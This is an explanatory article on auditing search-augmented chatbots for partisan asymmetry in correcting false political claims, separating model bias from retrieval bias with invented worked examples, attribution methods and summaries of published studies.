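# Separating model bias from retrieval bias when chatbots with web search correct false political claims

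## How a chatbot with web search corrects a false claim

A search-augmented chatbot can search the web and use the results in its answer. ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Grok (xAI) can all do this, and people ask them political questions. A 2026 Pew Research Center survey, cited in *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026), found that 42% of US adults use chatbots to search for information. On the day of the November 2026 midterm elections, about 10% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics (Anthropic, *Looking back on the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

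Some of these questions contain a false claim. A claim is left-coded if accepting it favours the political left or is more common on the left, and right-coded if the same is true of the right. If a chatbot corrects one side's false claims more reliably than the other's, the model may be responding differently to equally good evidence. The difference may also come from the web pages that the search returned. These causes can't be told apart from the chatbot's answer alone, because both affect the same text.

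### From the question to the verdict

After the 2024 US presidential election, a false, left-coded rumour spread among opponents of Donald Trump that Elon Musk's Starlink satellites had altered vote counts in Trump's favour. The most similar right-coded claim is the false one that Dominion voting machines switched votes from Trump to Joe Biden in 2020. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether Starlink changed the 2024 result.

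The model first produces either an answer or a search call, which is a short piece of structured output that passes a query to a search engine. If the model doesn't search, its answer rests on parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from training alone. Developers want models to search when a question concerns recent events, and the models mostly do. Anthropic reports in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched on 92% and 95%, respectively, of more than 600 test prompts about the midterms. But the sample prompts in that post are about which candidates are running, and the rate for rumours could be quite different.

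Even a model with no slant may search more often for one side's false claims than for the other's. The Dominion claim generated years of court filings and news reports, so it probably appears many times in a model's training data, and the model may answer without searching. A newer rumour is more likely to trigger a search. Fraud rumours tend to come from the side that has just lost, so in a given year one side's claims may be mostly old and the other's mostly new.

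Next, the model writes its search queries. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, studied this step by asking five models one simple question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for the 18 days before the midterms, recording more than 15,750 answers. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%, while GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and concentrated on positions. For the Starlink rumour, a query ending in "fact check" will tend to bring up debunkings, while one ending in "evidence" will bring up more pages by believers. A model that added "fact check" to its queries about right-coded claims more often than to those about left-coded ones would get a lopsided set of sources even from a neutral search engine.

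The query then goes to a search index, which here means a stored collection of pages and the rules for ranking them. Retrieval is the whole process of turning a question into a ranked set of documents for the model. Providers usually connect their own models to a search system of their choice (native search), and different indexes can hold different pages. Some publishers block AI companies' crawlers, while others sell them licences. If the index lacks the outlets with the most thorough debunkings of the Starlink rumour, the model has less to work with, regardless of any bias in the model itself. Miyazaki and Thompson found that most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when they got the same question on the same day. Different queries or different indexes could each produce an overlap this small, so the figure alone does not show how much each contributed.

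The search engine ranks pages, typically by how well their text matches the query, how much authority the site has and how recent the page is. These criteria are not based on party, but they can still have partisan effects. Large news organisations usually score well on authority. If they covered one rumour at length and another only briefly, the top results for the second are mostly blogs and social-media posts, some of which promote the rumour.

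For a few kinds of question, the companies choose the source themselves instead of relying on search ranking. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes two direct feeds into ChatGPT, one of voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works and one of live vote counts from the Associated Press. No such feed covers a rumour about satellites, so the answer depends on what the search returns.

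Whole pages are often too long to pass to the model, so many systems extract passages. A debunking often restates the rumour before rebutting it, so an extract that stops too early contains only the rumour. This error would affect both sides equally unless the outlets that check left-coded claims lay out their articles differently from those that check right-coded ones.

The model then writes the answer, drawing on the passages, its parametric knowledge and any training its developer gave it on political subjects. A correction states that the claim is false. A hedge stops short of that, for example by reporting that some people believe the claim and others dispute it, or by adding so many caveats that any judgement is obscured. The documentation for Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* includes a five-point scale that could be used to measure hedging. It runs from a clear and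 confident argument to a response so heavily hedged that its position is hard to make out. A slant in the model would be easiest to see at this step. Given equally strong debunkings of both rumours, a slanted model would call the Dominion claim false and the Starlink claim "disputed", or the reverse.

The citations are the last part of the answer and cover only a fraction of the material behind it. Miyazaki and Thompson found that around a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites and almost a fifth to the candidates' campaign sites. More than half of Claude's citations went to news sites, and it almost never cited government or campaign pages. Two equally firm corrections can therefore differ in how persuasive they are if one links to a state election office and the other to a magazine that the user distrusts, and counting corrections doesn't capture this difference. A cited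 page is also weak evidence of what caused the correction, because the model may have learned the verdict in training and then found a link to support it.

### Counting corrections

The correction rate is the share of false claims that the chatbot tells the user are false. Partisan asymmetry is the correction rate on right-coded false claims minus the rate on comparable left-coded ones, so a positive number means the chatbot corrects right-coded claims more often.

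In a hypothetical audit, a chatbot responds to 100 false claims from each side. It corrects 84 of the right-coded claims, hedges on 10 and accepts 6. Of the left-coded claims, it corrects 72, hedges on 22 and accepts 6. The asymmetry is 84% − 72% = +12 percentage points. Because the chatbot accepts the same number of false claims from each side, this result depends almost entirely on how the auditor scores hedges. Giving half credit for a hedge would produce scores of 89% and 83%, reducing the asymmetry to 6 points. The sample is also small. If the claims are independent draws from a larger pool, the usual 95% interval around the 12 points runs from just above zero to about 23.

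The more serious trouble lies in the word "comparable". Suppose that some of the claims have had wide debunking and others very little, and that the chatbot corrects 90% of the first kind and 60% of the second *whichever side they come from*. Suppose too that the auditor's right-coded sample happens to contain more of the widely debunked claims:

| Claims in the invented audit | Right-coded, corrected | Left-coded, corrected |
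|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked | 72 of 80 | 36 of 40 |
| Thinly debunked | 12 of 20 | 36 of 60 |
| All | 84 of 100 | 72 of 100 |

The totals and the 12-point asymmetry are the same as before, but here the asymmetry comes entirely from the mix of claims, because the chatbot treated similar claims the same way in every row.

A chatbot that corrects the Dominion rumour more firmly than the Starlink rumour may just be reflecting the amount of evidence. Georgia counted its 2020 presidential ballots by hand, and Fox News paid Dominion $787.5 million in 2023 to settle a defamation suit over the rumour. Few political falsehoods are as well documented. Election officials denied the Starlink rumour and fact-checkers examined it, but it then mostly faded from the news. Claims also differ in how hard they are to check. A false unemployment figure can be compared with the real one, which is easier than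 disproving a claim about a politician's secret plan. One side may also make more false claims than the other, and would then receive more corrections even if the chatbot corrected both sides at the same rate.

Matching claims on difficulty can hide some bias, because fact-checkers may examine one side's rumours more closely than the other's for reasons unrelated to how far the rumours spread or how much harm they do. In that case, how thoroughly a claim has been debunked partly reflects a political slant, and an auditor who adjusts for it removes part of the bias the audit was meant to measure. A chatbot that accurately repeats the published record would still pass that slant on to its users.

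Model bias is the partisan asymmetry that remains when the retrieved material is held constant and is balanced between the sides. Retrieval bias is the partisan asymmetry that comes from which sources the system retrieves and how it ranks them. Because the two can add up or cancel out, an overall asymmetry of zero doesn't prove that a system is fair, and working out how much each contributes to a measured asymmetry takes formulas as well as experiments.

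### Why the location of a slant matters

Developers can correct a slant in the model by changing its training or instructions. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude with rewards for traits such as discussing politics objectively, and adds instructions on neutrality to the system prompt, the text that the model receives before a conversation begins. If the slant comes from the sources, the search needs to change, which could mean using a different index, other ranking rules or licences with publishers that the search doesn't cover.

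Fixing the wrong component can do harm. If a model accurately summarises lopsided sources, retraining it until its final answers look balanced would teach it to discount what it retrieves, even on questions where the sources are fine. Replacing the search engine behind a slanted model would be expensive and would not remove the slant.

An outside observer normally sees only the final answer and a few links. Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes a Washington Post analysis in which ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments and Gemini presented arguments from both sides. This finding concerns the arguments in chatbots' answers rather than their handling of false claims. An engineer who wanted to act on it would still need to learn whether the lean persists with search switched off.

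### What the companies' own tests cover

The companies can see inside their systems, so their own evaluations are the natural place to look for tests that separate model bias from retrieval bias. The US government also has an interest in such tests. A July 2025 executive order seeks ideological neutrality in the AI models that federal agencies buy, though it was unclear how companies could comply, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*.

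In October 2025 OpenAI published its test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It consists of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, from "liberal charged" through neutral to "conservative charged", and a GPT-5 model grades the answers on five axes:

- user invalidation, which means dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms, beyond factual disagreement
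- user escalation, or amplifying the slant of the prompt
- personal political expression, where the model presents opinions as its own
- asymmetric coverage of legitimate viewpoints
- political refusals without a valid reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly charged liberal prompts made the models less objective than charged conservative prompts did. These results concern tone and framing. No axis measures how often the model tells a user that a false claim is false, and the first axis explicitly excludes factual disagreement.

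OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds because the total includes responses such as recipes and code. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted queries.

OpenAI excluded web search from the evaluation because "it involves separate systems for retrieval and source selection". This is defensible experimental design because, with search off, any lean in the answers must come from the model and its instructions, which makes the result easier to interpret. However, the scores do not describe the product as many people use it. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* made this objection, calling search-based answers a significant part of how GPT-5 functions.

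Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), published a month later, uses a different method. It has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposing political positions, such as a persuasive essay for each side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the responses, and the even-handedness score is the percentage of pairs it rates as similarly helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. To check the grader, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of the pairs, and the two models agreed on 92% of them; human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%.

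Anthropic lists the system prompts and reasoning settings for each model, but neither the post nor the accompanying documentation mentions a search tool. The scores therefore most likely describe models working from parametric knowledge, though Anthropic does not say so outright. They also do not measure correction. A second measure in the same evaluation records how often a response acknowledges opposing views (46% for Opus 4.1, 35% for Sonnet 4.5). This can even conflict with correction, because acknowledging opposing views helps the reader of an essay on tax policy but would be a hedge in an answer about Starlink and the vote count.

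Judging by the accounts cited here, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a partisan-bias score for its chatbot with search switched on. OpenAI told Axios in 2025 that more results from its bias test would follow within months, but the October 2026 version of its election post still refers readers to the 2025 evaluation. The post covers web search under the heading of reliable information and gives no bias result with search on. Anthropic's April 2026 election update reports separate tests of even-handedness and web search. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96% for even-handedness, but the search test recorded only whether a search took place, not the political leaning of the results. By October 2026 the even-handedness score had reached 99% for the Claude 5.5 models, according to Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026), which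 does not say whether search was on.

According to the same Financial Express report, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reviewed Claude at Anthropic's request. It found that Sonnet 4.5, which scored 94% on Anthropic's own test, was more likely to soften arguments for right-leaning positions.

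## What counts as the model's share and what counts as the sources' share

When a chatbot corrects one side's false claims more often than the other's, the model's share of the gap depends on what the auditor compares the chatbot with. Let A(m, r) be the partisan asymmetry of model m under retrieval condition r, where the retrieval condition is whatever determines which pages the model receives. A single value of A reflects the model and its sources together. An auditor can separate their shares only by subtracting one value of A from another, and different subtractions give different shares.

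With search off, the model has only its parametric knowledge, so A(m, off) measures what that knowledge contains about each side's claims and how firmly the model states it. With native search, A(m, native) measures the whole system as people use it. An auditor can also give every model the same documents, chosen so that the evidence against left-coded claims is as strong as the evidence against right-coded ones. The models do no searching in this case, so A(m, even) measures how the model reads the documents. A fixed index falls between native search and supplied documents. Every model searches the same collection of pages, as in an audit of chatbots in Persian, but writes its own queries, so the result reflects both searching and reading.

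Model bias, as defined earlier, is A(m, even), and retrieval bias is A(m, native) − A(m, even). Both measures require evenly matched evidence for the two political sides, which is hard to assemble. The auditor can give every model the same article debunking the Dominion rumour, but that article doesn't debunk the Starlink rumour, so the two sides need different documents. The auditor has to match those documents on strength of evidence, prestige of the source, length and date. If the match is poor, the error appears in A(m, even) and looks exactly like model bias.

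### One chatbot under three conditions

The figures in this table are invented. They describe one chatbot facing the same false claims three times.

| Condition (invented figures) | Right-coded claims corrected | Left-coded claims corrected | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search off | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Native search | 92% | 74% | 18 points |
| Even document set | 90% | 84% | 6 points |

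An auditor who compares results with search off and on finds that the asymmetry grows from 10 points to 18, and assigns 8 of the 18 points to retrieval. An auditor who uses the even document set as the baseline finds 6 points of asymmetry there, and assigns 12 to retrieval. Both calculations are valid, but they measure different effects. The 8 points are what search adds to a model that would otherwise answer from memory, which a company would want to know before turning search on for political questions. The 12 points are the part of the asymmetry that would disappear if search returned equally good evidence for both sides, which matters more to an engineer deciding whether to work on the index.

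The difference is clearer in the correction rates than in the asymmetries. Compared with no search, native search raises the correction rate by 12 points for right-coded claims and 4 points for left-coded ones. Compared with the even documents, it does slightly better on right-coded claims but 10 points worse on left-coded ones. So native search improves on the model's memory, but only the comparison with the even documents shows that it is a poor source of evidence against left-coded claims.

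Part of the model's own 10-point gap may have come from missing information, which would explain why it shrinks to 6 points with evenly matched documents. If many of the left-coded rumours began after the model's training ended, the model can't debunk them from memory but can with a good article. Documents can also widen the gap. A model that can debunk both sides' claims equally well from memory might give less weight to the outlets that debunk one side's claims, and that slant would not show up with search off.

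The gap may be smaller with the even documents simply because they push both correction rates towards 100%, which leaves less room for a difference. Comparing odds, meaning corrections divided by failures to correct, avoids this problem. With search off, the odds of a correction are 80/20 for right-coded claims and 70/30 for left-coded ones, a ratio of about 1.7. With the even documents, they are 90/10 and 84/16, and the ratio is again about 1.7. With native search, it is about 4. Measured in odds, search off and the even documents therefore give the same baseline, which removes the disagreement between 8 points and 12. Percentage points are still the better guide to how many users go uncorrected, but an auditor who reports that good documents made a model "less biased" should check that the finding holds on both scales.

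Turning search off is also an imperfect way to measure the model's share because, in a commercial product, it may change the instructions the model receives. A model without search may also hedge more about recent events because it was trained to be cautious about them. One evaluation compared models with and without search on claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Such results are easiest to interpret as measurements of what search adds.

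### Two models and two indexes

Suppose an auditor can run each of two models, P and Q, on each of two indexes, X and Y. The asymmetries below, in percentage points, are also invented.

| Asymmetry (invented figures) | Index X | Index Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 4 | 10 |
| Model Q | 6 | 20 |

Model P on index X has an asymmetry of 4 points and model Q on index Y has one of 20, a difference of 16. The model's share of that difference depends on whether the auditor changes the model or the index first. If the auditor starts from P on X and changes the model first, the asymmetry rises from 4 to 6, and changing the index then raises it to 20, so the model accounts for 2 points and the index for 14. If the auditor changes the index first, the asymmetry rises from 4 to 10, and changing the model then raises it to 20, so the model accounts for 10 points and the index for 6.

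The shares depend on the order because the two components interact. Moving from X to Y adds 6 points to P's asymmetry and 14 to Q's, and the 8-point difference cannot be assigned to either component alone. Q might give more weight than P to the partisan sites that are common in index Y. There is evidence that real models differ in this way, but it concerns fairness between social groups, not politics. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) varied the models, retrievers and sources, and found that adding retrieval often made small models (up to about 8 billion parameters) less fair.

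A standard way to get a single share for each component is to average over the orders. The model's share is then (2 + 10)/2 = 6 points and the index's is (14 + 6)/2 = 10. This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. The shares always add up to the whole difference, a component that never changes anything gets zero, and two components that always make the same difference get equal shares. With two components, the method splits the interaction equally, so the model gets its 2 points plus half of the 8, and the index gets its 6 points plus the other half.

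The even split is a convention, and nothing in the chatbot corresponds to it. Replacing P with Q increases the asymmetry by 2 points on X and by 10 on Y, but never by 6. A company considering a change of model should therefore expect the figure for the sources it uses. The Shapley value suits a summary of many systems, where nobody is considering a particular change, and a report that uses it should also print all four cells.

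It also needs all four cells, and auditors often have only two. Comparing two chatbots as shipped provides only P on X and Q on Y, so the 16 points can't be divided. Developers can connect many models to a search tool they choose, but they generally can't run one company's model on another company's private search system. An auditor who wants to divide an asymmetry among four components (the model, the query writer, the index and the ranking rules) needs 16 configurations to cover all 24 orders.

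### When the model writes its own queries

So far the auditor has chosen which index each model uses, and the pages have counted as external to the model. But in most search-augmented chatbots the model writes the queries, so replacing model P with model Q changes both the model that reads the pages and the pages it retrieves. Studies of query wording examine this step directly. Auditors can assign shares when one component feeds another by using methods from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians developed for causes that work partly through an intermediate step.

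The main definitions come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) uses hiring discrimination as one example. A court wants to know whether the employer would have acted differently if the applicant had been of another race or sex *and everything else had been the same*. Any effect of race or sex that passes through the applicant's qualifications is separate. The similar question for model bias is whether the chatbot would have treated a false claim differently if the claim's politics had been different and the evidence equally good.

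The same definitions apply to a change of model. The total effect of replacing model P with model Q is the change in asymmetry when everything downstream, including the queries and the pages, can also change. The controlled direct effect is the change when the investigator fixes the intermediate step at a chosen value z. Pearl writes this as E(Y_xz − Y_x\*z), the expected difference between the outcome under the new cause x and the outcome under the old cause x\*. In an audit, z is a document set, and the controlled direct effect is A(Q, z) − A(P, z).

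A natural direct effect keeps the intermediate step as it would have been without the change, so Q answers from the pages that P's queries retrieved. In a natural indirect effect, P answers from the pages that Q's queries retrieved.

The invented table can show both if its columns are redefined. Suppose P and Q now share one index, and let X stand for the pages that P's queries bring back and Y for the pages that Q's queries bring back. The total effect is still 20 − 4 = 16 points. The natural direct effect is 6 − 4 = 2 points and the natural indirect effect is 10 − 4 = 6, which add up to only 8. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes a four-way split by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, in which the remainder is called the mediated interaction. It equals the outcome with both changes, minus the outcomes with each change alone, plus the outcome with neither, so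 20 − 10 − 6 + 4 = 8. In an audit, this would mean that Q's queries bring back pages of a kind that Q handles less evenly than P does.

The model now accounts for all 16 points, because the index never changed. The 6 points of indirect effect pass through the sources, but removing them requires changing how Q searches. An auditor who looked only at the retrieved pages might call these 6 points retrieval bias and recommend a new index instead. Auditors who let the model write queries therefore have to state whether they count the query in the model's share or the sources' share, and query logs help to show whether that choice matters.

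Pearl also explains why holding variables constant can't isolate an indirect effect. No fixed set of sources would stop the model itself from influencing the answer. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect in a linear system, but it may not when there are interactions. The 12 points in the first example are therefore best described as the reduction to expect from making the sources even.

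The value chosen for the fixed variable also matters. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when he receives a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug appears to do nothing if aspirin is held at zero, its level without the drug, but has a visible effect if aspirin is held at a higher level. A document set containing only clear debunkings from well-known newsrooms could similarly conceal a model's slant if the slant appears only when some pages are ambiguous or partisan. An auditor can guard against this by using several balanced sets, including some with weak or conflicting evidence on both sides.

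Chatbots are easier to study than patients in one respect. Pearl, citing the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland, notes that measuring a natural effect would require testing the same people both with and without the treatment, which is rarely possible. With chatbots, an auditor can save the pages that P retrieved, give them to Q in a fresh session, and do the reverse a minute later. But many products don't let outsiders insert pages as though the search had returned them, and a model may treat pasted text differently from its own search results. If a model searches several times, each new query also depends on what it has already read, and replaying saved pages removes that dependence.

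### What separate measurements of the parts have found

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) measured each part of such a system separately in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a language model retrieved documents to answer from. Their systems consist of a corpus of documents, a language model, and an embedder, which is a smaller model that turns texts into lists of numbers so that the system can find the document closest to a question.

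The political test set has 200 questions, each with a liberal and a conservative answer to choose from. One asks how changing the minimum wage affects workers and businesses, and offers a better standard of living for the low-paid against job losses. All the scores run from −1 (entirely liberal) to +1 (entirely conservative). Kim and colleagues computed the score for the documents in the corpus, for the single document that the embedder retrieved for each question, for the language model's choices without a document, and for its choices with one. They then built systems with differently slanted embedders, 20 for politics and 20 for gender, each connected to six open language models, and fitted the equation

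R = s·E + L + ε

Here R is the bias of the whole system, E is the bias of the retrieved documents, and L is the bias of the language model without a document. The sensitivity s measures how strongly the system's bias follows that of the documents. The last term, ε, covers everything else, such as irrelevant or poor documents. Across all six models, R rose roughly linearly with E.

The unmodified embedder retrieved documents that leaned liberal, with a score of −0.43. This is how five of the language models did with and without them, along with the document lean that would have brought each system to zero:

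| Model | No document | With the retrieved document | Document lean needed for a neutral system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | +0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | +0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | +0.53 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 |

The sixth model, Gemma 2 9B, went from −0.14 to −0.25. For the Llama and Mistral models, adding liberal-leaning documents made a liberal-leaning system less liberal. An auditor who could only compare results with retrieval on and off would conclude that retrieval pushed the system to the right, although the retrieved documents leaned left. It seems that the models followed the documents, which were less one-sided than the models' own choices.

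This is a problem for the equation. If L is −0.81 and E is −0.43, any positive sensitivity should take the system's bias below −0.81, yet with Llama 405B it was −0.47. The ε term has to make up the difference, and it is far too large to be noise. A line through the two published points for Llama 405B (−0.47 with documents at −0.43, and zero with documents at +0.04) has a slope of about 1 and gives a system bias of about −0.04 with neutral documents. The same method gives about −0.24 for Llama 8B. These estimates are rough because they assume that the unmodified embedder lies on the line fitted to the modified ones. Even so, they suggest that the bias with neutral documents was a small fraction of the bias with no documents, which illustrates the distinction between A(m, even) and A(m, off) with real data.

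Part of the drop may come from the wording of the prompts. The prompt asked for the best answer when there was no document, but for the best answer *based on the context* when there was one, so the model received both a document and an instruction to follow it. A commercial chatbot works under other instructions and could respond quite differently to the documents it retrieves.

The last column of the table shows that a system can be neutral when the model and its documents slant in opposite directions. Mistral's answers balanced only when its documents had a clear conservative lean. Kim and colleagues present this as a way to correct bias, and it works without retraining the language model. It fails when a model leans strongly but hardly responds to documents, as Qwen 2 7B did. It would also be an odd way to correct a fact-checking system, because it requires choosing documents for their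 politics.

The results apply only partly to audits of how chatbots correct false claims. Each system retrieved a single document, whereas search-augmented chatbots usually read several, and all the language models were older open models. E also includes any slant in the corpus, since an embedder can only retrieve what is there. The documents' leanings were judged by a language model, GPT-4o-mini. In a check with left, centre and right labels, it agreed with human annotators 60% of the time, though the annotators agreed with one another only 64% of the time. The most important limit is that the questions ask for a choice between two defensible opinions, neither of which is false. A model's answers could readily follow documents on the minimum wage but not documents claiming that satellites changed an election.

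Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, removed the first of these limits. They gave four open models two, three or five documents. For each position in the list, they drew from a conservative pool with a set probability and from a liberal pool otherwise. An 80% chance of a conservative document gives that position an expected score of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = +0.6. Their equation replaces s·E with a sum in which each position has its own weight. For politics, it explained between 90% and 99% of the variance in bias for combinations left out of the fitting. Llama and Gemma depended most on the first documents in the list, while Qwen's weights were more even across positions. Tests with a fixed document set should therefore present it in several orders, so that the effect of order isn't mistaken for a property of the model.

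Zhao and colleagues also report refusals, which can reverse a conclusion about bias. Gemma 2 9B seems to have leaned less liberal on the questions it answered when it was given one document from a politically balanced collection. Its overall bias score moved the other way, from −0.10 without documents to −0.165 with one. That score counts a refusal as zero, and without documents Gemma refused 89% of the 200 questions. The published figures imply that it answered 22, choosing the liberal option 21 times and the conservative option once. With a document it answered 169, choosing the liberal option 101 times and the conservative option 68 times. Its lean on answered questions therefore fell from about −0.91 to −0.20, though the −0.91 is uncertain because the 22 questions may have been unusual. An audit of false claims faces the same problem with hedges, which are likely to be more common with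 search off, and needs to report them separately for each condition.

Two earlier studies swapped the components of a system one at a time. They concern social groups, so they are more relevant for their method than for their findings about bias in politics. *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used questions for which an item about a man and an item about a woman were both relevant, and measured which one the system favoured. The retriever had the largest influence. A keyword-based retriever favoured women, a small embedder was close to balanced, and a larger embedder from the same family favoured men. The components that compress the retrieved text or decide whether to retrieve made little difference overall. The language model mattered too, and Llama 3 70B favoured men more consistently than the 8B version did. When the researchers supplied the correct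 documents by hand, putting the woman's document first instead of the man's moved the score from −0.13 to −0.01, where negative values favour men.

In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) varied the share of biased documents from 0% to 100% in 20-point steps, using two Llama models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. A 20% share was enough to produce biased answers. Fairness often got worse even when every document was clean. Hu and colleagues attribute this to increased confidence, because models with documents to draw on gave fewer "I don't know" answers, and some of the definite answers that replaced them were biased. Clean documents shrank the gap in the invented chatbot above, but these results show that they can also widen it, so an auditor can't assume that A(m, off) is an upper limit on A(m, even).

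In a separate test on the two GPT models, Hu and colleagues changed the retrieval components. Switching to keyword search or reranking the results made little difference to the toxicity of the output, expanding the query reduced it slightly, and summarising the documents before passing them on reduced it most. These results need not contradict Wu and colleagues' finding that the retriever mattered most, because Hu and colleagues used a collection in which *every* document was biased, so a new ranking could only replace one biased document with another. A component's measured share depends on how much the other components allow it to change the output. The results of swapping one component at a time therefore depend on the starting point, as do those of the two orders in the table of models and indexes, and neither study averaged over starting points.

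### How many false claims an audit needs

Each of these comparisons subtracts one asymmetry from another, and each asymmetry is already a difference between two correction rates. The result combines the sampling error of four rates, so audits need to be larger than one might expect.

Suppose an auditor wants to detect a 6-point change in asymmetry between two conditions, such as native search and an even document set, and all the correction rates are near 85%. With n claims per side, each rate has a sampling variance of 0.85 × 0.15 / n, or 0.1275/n. If the two conditions use different claims, the four variances add up to 0.51/n. A two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change, when that change is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Solving for n gives

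n = 2.8² × 0.51 / 0.06² ≈ 1,100 claims per side

Testing the same claims in both conditions lets an audit use far fewer claims, because a claim that is easy to debunk in one condition is usually easy in the other, and the shared difficulty cancels out. If the outcomes for the same claim correlate at 0.6, the variance falls by 60% and the audit needs about 440 claims per side. At these rates, a correlation of 0.6 means that the two conditions lead to different verdicts on roughly one claim in ten. An auditor can measure this rate of disagreement in a small pilot before choosing a sample size.

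An audit with 100 claims per side can reliably detect only changes of at least about 13 points if it reuses its claims, or 20 points if it uses different ones. With reused claims, it would detect the 12-point difference in the first invented example about three times in four but would miss the 8-point one more often than not. With different claims, it would probably miss both. Telling the 12-point and 8-point results apart requires detecting the 4-point difference between search off and even documents, which takes about 1,000 reused claims per side. An interaction needs more claims than a simple difference of the same size because it involves eight correction rates. With reused claims, detecting an 8-point interaction between two models and two indexes takes about 500 claims per side, and detecting a 6-point one takes about 890.

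These numbers assume that the claims are independent. Auditors often enlarge a sample by rewording each rumour several times, but this adds less information than using new rumours. If the results for five versions of a rumour correlate at 0.5, the five provide as much information as about 1.7 separate rumours. At that correlation, an audit that needs 440 independent claims per side would need about 1,320 reworded claims per side, made up of five versions each of 264 rumours.

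## Evidence from switching search on and off

Switching search off and on is the easiest comparison to run on a commercial model because auditors don't need access to the company's index. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran it on thousands of political claims in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They measured how accurately models rated the claims but did not break the results down by party, so the study does not measure partisan asymmetry. It does show how much search can change a model's verdicts, and how many other things can change at the same time.

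The claims come from PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site that has rated statements by politicians and social-media users since 2007. Its six labels are True, Mostly true, Half true, Mostly false, False and Pants on fire, which it uses for false claims that are also ridiculous. DeVerna and colleagues asked 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to predict the label, and allowed "not enough information" as a seventh answer. Each prompt gave the claim and the name of whoever made it. The main results cover the 6,137 claims for which every model returned a valid answer in every condition.

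All the models except the two GPT search versions, which always had search available, rated the claims using only what they had learned in training. The two Gemini models that supported search also rated the claims with search on. The researchers then repeated each test with a prompt that included summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database of about 24,000.

The main score is macro F1. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that match PolitiFact's, and recall is the share of PolitiFact's uses that the model reproduces. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either one is low. Macro F1 is the unweighted average over the six labels, so the True label, with 639 claims, counts as much as the False label, with 1,931. For example, GPT-4o's search version with six summaries had a precision of 1.00 on Pants on fire but a recall of 0.64, so its F1 for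 that label was 2 × 1.00 × 0.64 / 1.64 = 0.78. Its F1 on the other labels ranged from 0.91 to 0.97, and its macro F1 was 0.92, the best in the study.

| Macro F1 | Neither | Search | Six summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

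Before rounding, search raised the score by 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4o mini. It lowered the score slightly for both Gemini models. The summaries raised macro F1 by an average of 233% across all models and settings, but the percentage depends heavily on the starting score. GPT-4o with search gained only 21% because it was already at 0.76, while one Llama model that started at 0.15 gained 351%. Models that reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average than standard ones.

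The scores without search are very low. Answering "False" every time would match PolitiFact on 31% of these claims, and GPT-4o without search matched it on 27%. The six-point scale accounts for some of this. If a model rates a Pants on fire claim as False, the label is wrong, but the user still learns that the claim is false. Macro F1 counts that rating as an error, so these scores can't be converted into correction rates.

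### What the search models cited

With search and no summaries, about 64% of GPT-4o's answers and 63% of GPT-4o mini's contained a link. For each model, about seven in ten of those answers linked to PolitiFact's article on the same claim (46% of all GPT-4o's answers and 44% of all GPT-4o mini's). With the summaries added, 59% of all GPT-4o's answers and 45% of all GPT-4o mini's linked to that article. Other frequent sources included factcheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press and CNN.

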